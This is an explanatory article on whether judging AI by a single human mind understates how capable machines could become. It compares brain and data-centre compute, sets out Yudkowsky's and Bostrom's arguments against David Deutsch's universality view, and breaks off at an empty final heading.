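# Do human-scale mental models underestimate possible machine intelligence?

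## Brains, computers and what "intelligence" means here

People who use a human-scale mental model of artificial intelligence (AI) judge machines by comparison with one human mind. They commonly picture an advanced AI either as a very clever person, like Einstein with a network connection, or as a computer with about the processing power of one brain. The question is whether either picture leads them to underestimate how capable machines could become.

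The question combines three separate claims. The first is that people anchor on themselves, meaning they start from the human case and adjust too little away from it. The second is that machines could far exceed the best human performance. The third is that being smarter than us would involve something more than greater speed or a bigger memory. Someone can accept the first claim and still think there is little room above human performance, or accept the second and think machines will surpass us only in speed. An experiment on how people judge chatbots therefore cannot settle how far machines could surpass the best physicist.

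### Intelligence and superintelligence

Intelligence here means performance across many tasks, well beyond exams. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom along with book learning (Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*). The definition covers what a system gets done, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, lacks the breadth this definition requires because it is superhuman in one domain and useless in nearly all others.

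Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start from the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine could outdo any individual scientist and still fall short of a whole research field, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on the definition used.

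In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design better ones, which would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition leaves open whether the machine would think the same thoughts as a person but faster, or think thoughts no person could.

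Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, splits the idea along those lines. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises the three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster. A working simulation of somebody's brain, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would get through a year of thinking in about 53 minutes.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects working together. Companies and academic fields are mild present-day cases. Such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts.
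- **Quality superintelligence** can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, even if it is no quicker at ordinary ones. Bostrom's analogy is the difference between humans and other animals. Extra time alone, on this way of thinking, would not get a chimpanzee to algebra.

Bostrom adds that each form could eventually build the others, so although they differ in what they can do directly, they may all end up able to do the same things indirectly. Much of the dispute is about whether he is right and whether the quality form is a separate form at all.

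### The brain and the computer in numbers

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. Scientists usually put their number at 86 billion, down from 100 billion before 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a study of four male brains. With so small a sample, the true average could be from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women, and its data give a range of 61 to 73 billion, but nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

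Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where a signal from one cell raises or lowers the voltage of the next. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but firing uses energy, and most fire far less often. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second.

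The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts. Working memory, which keeps a phone number in mind while one dials it, holds only a few items at a time.

Comparing the brain with a computer requires a common unit, usually the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith's simplest estimate for the brain multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. Adding one signal's effect to the receiving cell's voltage takes one FLOP, so the brain would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Learning and more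 complicated behaviour inside the cells could raise the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The minimum may be much lower than what is enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many will do but not how few. The estimates also depend on which details of the brain matter. One figure Carlsmith collected, for a simulation that follows single molecules, is 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

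The table below compares the brain with Rubin, the AI chip that the American company NVIDIA scheduled for the second half of 2026, and with the largest AI data centres. The chip's memory figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Its power and arithmetic figures come from dividing NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site by the site's 40,000 chips. The power figure for data centres comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

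Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an older NVIDIA chip. It puts Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* converts each unit to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All the FLOP/s figures for machines assume 8-bit numbers, a coarse precision that Carlsmith guessed would be enough for modelling synapses.

| | Human brain | One Rubin chip | Largest AI data centres |
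|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 W | about 2,500 W, as a share of the site | about 1,037 MW (Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, November 2026) |
| Arithmetic | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's plausible range) | about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (Meta Prometheus, May 2026) |
| Memory for immediate use | a few items | 288 gigabytes | about 12 million gigabytes per 100 MW of Rubin chips |

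The memory row compares unlike things, since nobody knows how to convert "a few items" into gigabytes. The power figure for New Carlisle is the capacity available to the computing hardware, which may not use all of it, and it excludes cooling. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Now take a round case, a site that draws one gigawatt, or a billion watts. Divide by the brain's 20 watts and the answer is 50 million. The site uses as much power as 50 million brains, roughly the population of Spain. (At 12 watts a brain it would be 83 million, at 25 watts 40 million.)

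Watts measure the power a machine draws, so a wasteful machine scores higher than an efficient one doing the same work. The figure therefore can't be read as 50 million minds' worth of thinking. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts a typical laptop processor at 150 watts, about as much power as seven human brains use, but a laptop doesn't do the thinking of seven people.

The answer also depends on the unit. Dividing the Prometheus site's computing speed by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain gives 1.5 million brains, while the two ends of his plausible range give 15,000 and 150 million. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that FLOP/s could be the wrong measure for a nervous system, so even these figures may mean little.

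In animals, too, the arrangement of a brain's parts evidently matters a great deal, and totals of neurons or watts don't measure it. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the usual human figure. They found 97.5% of these in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and suggest a link with the senses and movement.

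The figures count against the idea that engineers would naturally stop at a single brain's worth of hardware. One Rubin chip has about 17 times the capacity of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ estimate, and companies install chips by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Training, test-time compute and ratings

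Hardware needs software to do anything, and today's AI systems get most of their software from training. The developer runs the system on huge numbers of examples or practice problems and adjusts it along the way. Training takes far more computation than using the trained system. In an example Carlsmith gives, an image classifier called ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to produce working software. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

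Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. With more of it, the model can write a longer chain of reasoning, search through more possibilities, or produce many answers and select one. Genewein and colleagues note that this can extend a model's abilities beyond what training alone gave it. A model therefore has no single level of ability. The same system may fail a problem on a budget of a few cents and solve it with thousands of dollars. A fair comparison with a person has to state how much computation the machine used and how long the person had.

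For games there is a well-tested way to compare players, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose a program rated 3,200 meets a grandmaster rated 2,800. The exponent is (2,800 − 3,200)/400 = −1, and 10⁻¹ is 0.1, so the program's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games it should collect about 91 points. Another 400 points of rating would raise that to 99.

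The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. It also sets no maximum rating. A 400-point lead over an opponent predicts a player's results against that opponent in the rated game, but it doesn't mean the player is ten times as intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements as of late 2026, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects,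 but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

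## The view that human yardsticks make possible minds look too small

Some writers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, think that anyone who measures machines against people will overlook most of the range of possible minds. They argue first that the human brain is a poor guide to what is possible, and then turn to the advantages of computers.

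### The village idiot and Einstein

When Yudkowsky lectured on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line with "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that people find this scale natural because they deal socially only with other people. His own scale is longer. The mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, and it extends right towards such things as a "Jupiter brain", an imagined computer the size of a planet.

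The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the longer line at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky also reports the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seem to use a scale with even steps from mouse to chimpanzee, village idiot, average person, college professor and so on up to Einstein. On that scale, an average person is as far from a professor as a mouse is from a chimpanzee.

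Yudkowsky bases his argument on brain design, not on planet-sized brains, which he concedes come from fiction and are not evidence of anything. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are small adjustments to the same design. The village idiot's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that the two people are also close together in intelligence, so a scale running from one to the other covers only a narrow range.

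The inference holds only if small differences in brain design produce only small differences in ability. The list of organs can't establish that, since chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky's own later work also includes a case that counts against this assumption. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the mathematician John von Neumann to mark the top of the human range. Von Neumann's scientific output was well over twice the average, but he does not seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size. So two brains of nearly the same design can produce very different results, which is roughly what Hofstadter's objection implies.

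The von Neumann case also supports Yudkowsky's view, though. If small changes to a human brain are enough to produce a von Neumann, an engineer who can make large changes has even more reason to expect a mind beyond von Neumann's. But the design that human brains share doesn't establish any distances on the longer scale of possible minds, which has no units. Data on how widely people differ at particular tasks are better evidence of how wide the human range is.

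### The argument from evolutionary constraint

The human yardstick is also suspect because evolution built the brain under limits that have little to do with thinking. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, calls the human level an accidental marker rather than a natural plateau. Neurons fire slowly, and a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's birth canal. The body also has to feed the brain, which, as Yudkowsky notes, already takes about 20% of the body's energy. Engineers, however, can make a computer as big as a building and supply it with as much electricity as a town uses.

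Yudkowsky doubts that human heads are already as large as childbirth allows. Some people have unusually large heads, and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for bigger brains, which weakens the birth canal as an explanation for where human intelligence stopped. Difficult childbirth would still explain why there are no superintelligent mutants with heads three times the normal size, even if such heads would work.

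Yudkowsky uses an argument from economics against the possibility that extra thinking had stopped being worthwhile. If a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would bring it no benefit, the species will evolve a smaller brain. In the same way, a household whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when it gets more efficient bulbs. But the brains of human ancestors grew as they became more efficient, reaching about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefits of a larger brain must have outweighed its drawbacks over that period.

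Yudkowsky allows that the returns may have levelled off since. Even that would not show that brains had reached a limit on thinking, because evolution selects for surviving offspring, and very clever people, such as von Neumann, who had one child, may not have many.

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a remark that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes. His reasoning is roughly that intelligence rose by small steps among our ancestors, and the first species clever enough to start a civilisation did so. On this account, technology then developed much faster than genes can change, so the people who now build computers have brains not much better than the minimum needed to start a civilisation.

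If so, humans are near the minimum for that ability, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were also at the maximum. The argument doesn't establish how high the maximum is, since it would be equally sound if the best possible mind were slightly better than ours or enormously better. It also attributes civilisation mostly to individual brains. Yudkowsky points out that humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they know, and that the more of our success one attributes to numbers and writing, the less is left for better brains to explain.

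The human brain also did not evolve to do science. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can do it only by repurposing a general ability to reason that helped their ancestors survive, whereas developers could train AI researchers for science alone. Such systems could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is five years old. Yudkowsky, in *My Childhood Role Model*, compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, far more than anyone achieves.

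Yudkowsky's evidence that the human mind is badly designed consists mostly of failures at arithmetic and formal logic. The brain has trillions of synapses, yet most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Many fail the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. He admits that no single study shows the mind to be badly designed overall, and that his view is an impression from long familiarity with the psychology of error. The examples show plenty of room for improvement in arithmetic and formal logic, where ordinary software has long done better than people. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as choosing a good research problem, where nobody has an ideal answer to compare people's choices with.

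### What computers add

Even a machine that reasoned exactly like a person would have advantages from running on a computer. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list six, and say that all six grow with computing power. An AI is a program, so unlike a brain, it can run on any sufficiently powerful computer and be copied, along with its memory, without error.

Some of the advantages are larger versions of abilities people already have. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and faster hardware and suitable sensors could increase both its input and its output. More computing power lets it finish a chain of steps sooner or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory grows as engineers add hardware to store and move information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or about 1,500 pages,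 according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A person's working memory holds a few items.

The other advantages are stranger. An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running, and remain the same mind. Once a developer has trained one specialist, thousands of exact copies can start work with everything it has learned, limited only by the hardware available to run them. Copies can also share what they learn by exchanging recordings of their experience or, if they are similar enough, the numerical adjustments that training makes to their internal settings. More hardware lets more copies gather experience and pass it on. However, Genewein and colleagues mention that watching somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them.

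For the growth itself they multiply three yearly rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms need about a third of the computation for the same result:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Over the past decade, effective computing power grew about tenfold a year, rounding down. If that trend held for another ten years, it would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰. For every copy of an AI that can run today, there would be room for more copies than there are people on Earth. People benefit from faster computers too, but they can't use them to enlarge their own working memory or copy their best colleague.

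Genewein and colleagues also give some disadvantages of machines. Brains may be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less energy than digital. The paper cites N. Lawrence, who argues that because people can communicate only a small fraction of what they think, they have to form compact, deep models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in and send out everything may never need such models and so may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but say they don't know whether that is enough.

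Copying is also why Genewein and colleagues set such a high standard for superintelligence. One AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it hard to say whether to compare it with a person or an organisation. They avoid the problem by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. These hypothetical experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, given ten years and no such limit, they might build a superintelligence and have it do the task. The machine should also finish at least ten times faster than the experts.

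They considered a different test, under which a system would count as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference. They rejected this test partly because it could set the bar much higher if people working with AI become far more capable themselves.

They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". That qualification matters because, as they say elsewhere, running more copies of a system doesn't make any one copy cleverer. Most of the six advantages consist of speed, memory or numbers, so someone who thinks machines can surpass us only in those ways could accept nearly the whole list.

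Intelligence Explosion lists two more advantages that would improve the thinking itself. A machine could hold beliefs and pursue goals much more rationally than people do, and it could inspect and rewrite its own methods of thought, whereas people have almost no access to theirs. Intelligence Explosion predicted that engineers would achieve this rationality by building programs around ideal probability theory. Today's leading models were instead trained on enormous amounts of human text, so the claim about rationality now needs separate evidence.

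### Thinking 10,000 times faster

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have put a number on the advantage in speed. They explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that reproducing the effect of a single spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, takes 1,000 switches one after another. With one billion switches a second,

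$$\frac{10^9 \text{ switches per second}}{10^3 \text{ switches per spike} \times 10^2 \text{ spikes per second}} = 10^4$$

The machine would get through human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person.

The 1,000 steps are serial, so each has to wait for the one before. Any number of other transistors can work in parallel, which adds to the cost of the machine but doesn't slow it down. The brain can do few serial steps in a short time. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience, which says that because neurons fire about a hundred times a second, anything the brain does in a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, however many billions of neurons take part. An ordinary processor from 2013 could do 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹²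 remarks.

Both inputs to the estimate seem to favor the brain. Most neurons fire far less often than a hundred times a second, and Yudkowsky and Soares think 1,000 steps per spike is more than a machine would need. However, the 1,000 steps cover only the information a spike carries, not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that processing took well over 1,000 serial steps, but they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take. They also don't claim to predict how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron's chemistry.

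Language models let us compare the estimate with real machines. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so how fast it writes for one user is a rough measure of its serial speed. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, writes 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the setting, and that GPT-6 Astra writes 71.

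In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) and the discussion beneath it, the researcher Ege Erdil equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second and says a fast typist manages one word a second. By that conversion, GPT-6 Astra writes about 28 times as fast as a person types, which is a few hundred times less than the estimate. The model's lead over human reading is much smaller, since Erdil considers 50 tokens a second not far from human reading speed. Nobody knows how many tokens equal one second of human thought, so none of these ratios is a true measure of thinking speed. A high token rate also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to produce the first token of its answer and averages 19.2 minutes on each task in Artificial Analysis's test set.

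Erdil explains why a language model generates text so slowly on a chip that ticks a billion times a second. To produce a token, a typical large model must do about 200 matrix multiplications (operations on large grids of numbers) in sequence. On the NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, each takes at least 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently, partly because fetching numbers from memory takes many ticks. All 200 therefore take at least 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second.

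These figures allow a comparison closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's own. The chip takes 100 microseconds per multiplication, so it does 10,000 in sequence every second. If each multiplication counts as one round of firing in the brain, which is a crude equivalence, the chip runs through its steps 100 times as fast as a brain does. That lead is large, but it is a hundredth of the one Yudkowsky and Soares estimated.

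Erdil himself went further, writing in 2024 that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models think faster than people. A large model uses 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, so a computer with the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil prefers to compare total computation, which is a sensible measure of how much thinking gets done. But it doesn't show how long one line of thought has to take, which is what the 10,000-times estimate is about.

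The measured speeds reflect how companies choose to build and run their models, and cost strongly influences those choices. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic offers customers of its newer model a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. An engineer who replied to Erdil worked out a more extreme case, in which each of a model's 175 billion connections has its own multiplying circuit. Such a model might run a million times faster than a brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 chip. Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit signals crossing so large a chip. The engineer proposed using many smaller chips with optical links, and the two did not reach agreement.

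One company has since built something like this on a small scale. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, makes a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired into it, and says it delivers more than 17,000 tokens a second to each user. By Erdil's conversion that is 6,800 words a second, or 6,800 times the speed of a fast typist, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. However, the model dates from July 2024 and has only 8 billion adjustable numbers. Willison (2026) reports in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas also had to store those numbers very coarsely, with 3 or 6 bits each. The chip is good evidence that silicon can produce text thousands of times faster than a person, but not that a model able to do a scientist's work would run at that speed.

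Models could probably run still faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern lists ten ways to reduce delay, including shorter chains of reasoning, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and chips made for a single model. Gwern would not be surprised if together they cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. But several of these methods shrink the model, and Erdil replies to such claims that developers can usually gain speed by accepting worse answers.

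The estimate is therefore best read as a claim about what the hardware permits. Once somebody has software that thinks as well as a person, slow switches will not limit a machine to human speed. The estimate does not cover when that software will exist or how much hardware each such mind would need. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it possible that the first advanced AI would need so much computing power that it would think more slowly than humans.

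He also relied less on speed than the 10,000 figure might suggest. He wrote that people who merely thought faster would not be superintelligences. Humans are the dominant species on the planet without having the fastest neurons, and he expected better methods of thinking to matter more than speed.

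## The view that machines can exceed us only in speed and memory

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks no machine could have a method of thinking that people are unable to use. His argument has five steps:

1. **A universal computer can run any program.** In *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch writes that a general-purpose computer can imitate whatever a physical object does, in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory.
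2. **The brain is a universal computer.** Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, that only speed and memory limit which programs a brain can run.
3. **People are universal explainers.** They create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, an account Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, adds that anything that thinks, whether biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.
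4. **No idea is beyond people in principle.** An AGI might reach an explanation sooner or hold more of it in mind at once, but it could not have a concept that people are inherently unable to understand.
5. **People can add speed and memory.** They have done so since the invention of writing, and the technology that makes machines think faster could speed up human thought as well.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory in our brains, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If our brains lack something that no extra hardware could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained,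 and Deutsch considers believing that no better than believing in Persephone and the other Greek gods.

Deutsch also considered whether some abilities need special hardware. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on one part of the brain, and somebody is born without that part. The part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals and released the same chemicals could replace it and give the person the missing ability.

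### What Deutsch does not claim

Deutsch does not say that people and machines will be equally capable in practice. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) would take a human brain longer than the age of the universe to solve. In *Creative Blocks* he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people.

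Nobody thinks such a person's neurons fire thousands of times faster than other people's, so most of the difference must come from better ideas and ways of working. A machine could have the same advantage over us, and Deutsch's argument would still hold as long as people could in principle learn what the machine knows. "Only speed and memory" therefore describes the differences that would remain after unlimited learning, not how far ahead machines could get.

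Some of Deutsch's admirers go further. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, Brett Hall argues that all people have an equal capacity to learn because they are universal explainers. The blog post *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) attributes much the same view to Deutsch and objects that computers that can all run the same programs still differ in speed and memory. The objection is sound, but Deutsch himself makes an exception for speed and memory.

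He also uses "AGI" more strictly than most researchers, to mean a program that creates explanations and chooses its own goals. Unlike a chess program, which can only try to win, an AGI could play for the most interesting position or refuse to play. In 2012 he thought the field had made no progress towards such a program in six decades.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post, applies Deutsch's idea to language models and concludes that they only remix their training data. But in the extracts that Nat Eliason collected from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's test is whether the program or its designer created the knowledge in the program's output. AI systems have since proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before, so their designers can't have put those proofs in.

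The claim that technology can equalise speed and memory includes no timescale. Nobody knows how to add chips to a working brain, and Patel told Deutsch he doubted that it would be easy. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) also predicts that the biological part of an enhanced brain would stay the same size while the artificial part grew, until the biological part no longer contributed anything. People might keep up with machines this way, but they would have to become mostly machine.

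### Running a program and understanding it

A laptop is also a universal computer, if its owner keeps adding memory, but it doesn't understand quantum theory. Deutsch accepts this, and he guessed in the interview that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the necessary changes to its neurons. By his account, people differ from apes mainly in their software, and nobody yet knows how that software works. A theorem about computers can't show that the software has no blind spots, so Deutsch needs a separate argument that people can explain anything.

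Part of Deutsch's argument is what he calls the "jump to universality". An ancient numeral system could add symbols for larger numbers, but beyond the largest symbol people had to go back to tallying. Once a digit's value depended on its position, ten symbols were enough for every whole number. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain also arrived all at once. He is less certain of this than his conclusion might suggest, since in *The Beginning of Infinity* he allows that there could be other levels of universality and only "tentatively" assumes that there are not.

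The comparison with Greek gods is weaker. A part of the world that only a superhuman mind could explain would still have an explanation, so it would not be supernatural. When Patel asked what could prove him wrong, Deutsch said no experiment could, because the theory is philosophical. He thinks anyone who proposes a limit on human understanding has to explain why it exists. Without that requirement, he said, one could just as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier.

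That is a reasonable demand of anyone who names a particular limit. It is less convincing as a reason to think no limits exist, because people might not notice a limit on their own thinking. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* remarks that a person who met an idea no human could think of would notice only confusion.

Another commenter distinguishes computing something from understanding it. With unlimited paper and time, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give gigantic results. But he would have little idea what the answer meant, even if he followed every rule correctly.

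A language model makes the same point with realistic numbers. Suppose a large model needs 10¹² operations to produce one token, and a patient clerk with a pencil does one operation a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one token takes

$$\frac{10^{12}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Clerks could in principle do everything the model does, but a single clerk would need about 32,000 years to produce one token. A million clerks who divided the work perfectly would need about 12 days per token, and about 32 years for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

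The clerks would not need to understand the answer either. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man would not understand Chinese even if the whole arrangement did. Similarly, the clerks could carry out every step of the search for a proof without knowing that the result was a proof.

Deutsch could reasonably reply that the clerks could read and study the finished proof. An idea that takes 32,000 years to find by hand might take an afternoon to learn. The example therefore shows that people can equal a machine in principle and still be hopelessly behind it in practice, but it doesn't show that there are ideas people can't understand.

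Finite memory raises a similar problem. A universal computer, strictly defined, has unlimited memory, which no brain has. People also cannot wipe a brain and reload it, so they may be stuck with some inborn way of organising their thoughts. Defenders of Deutsch reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it, and critics concede that AI systems are finite too.

Deutsch distinguishes running out of time or memory from being unable to do a kind of computation at all. For example, no computer inside the universe could simulate the whole universe, but only because it would run out of memory.

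The distinction is sound, but memory on paper isn't equivalent to memory in the head. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A commenter answers that the pencil helped because Einstein could bring the important points back into his mind and reason with them. If an explanation had too many important points for him to do that, Einstein and his pencil together might understand it even though he didn't understand it himself.

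The same commenter accepts that new hardware, if it worked seamlessly with his brain, might let his future self understand anything. But that future self couldn't come back and explain it to him, just as he couldn't explain to his nursery-school self how group theory, a branch of algebra, relates to semiconductors.

### People who cannot read a driving licence

The large differences in what people manage to learn are puzzling if people are universal explainers. Patel asked Deutsch whether the village idiot could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

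Deutsch replied that brain damage can put such tasks out of reach, but that a problem affecting a quarter of the population must be one of software. He said Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because Hall doesn't want it enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned a language they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a licence are in a similar position, except that they would have to learn much of a culture as well as a language.

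Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is about as close as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ. Inherited differences in hardware would explain both figures.

Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half years old. If adults unknowingly respond to some detail of a child's appearance, identical twins would get similar treatment even in different homes. He also said that genes can supply software, which a person can later change.

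Patel's explanation is simpler, since Deutsch's requires a cause that researchers have missed and that parents everywhere respond to without knowing it. But twin studies measure how people score after an ordinary upbringing, not what they could learn in 300 years with excellent teachers, which is closer to what Deutsch is talking about. The objection is therefore strong against Hall's claim that everyone has an equal capacity to learn, but much weaker against Deutsch's claim about what is possible in principle.

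Which of them is right matters less for machines. If inherited hardware makes some people cleverer, better hardware could make a machine cleverer still, and if the difference lies in software, engineers could try to write better software. Another podcast episode, *Computational and Explanatory Universality*, calls Patel's alternative "Hardware+Scaling". Patel admits that it has problems.

### A dog's mind at very high speed

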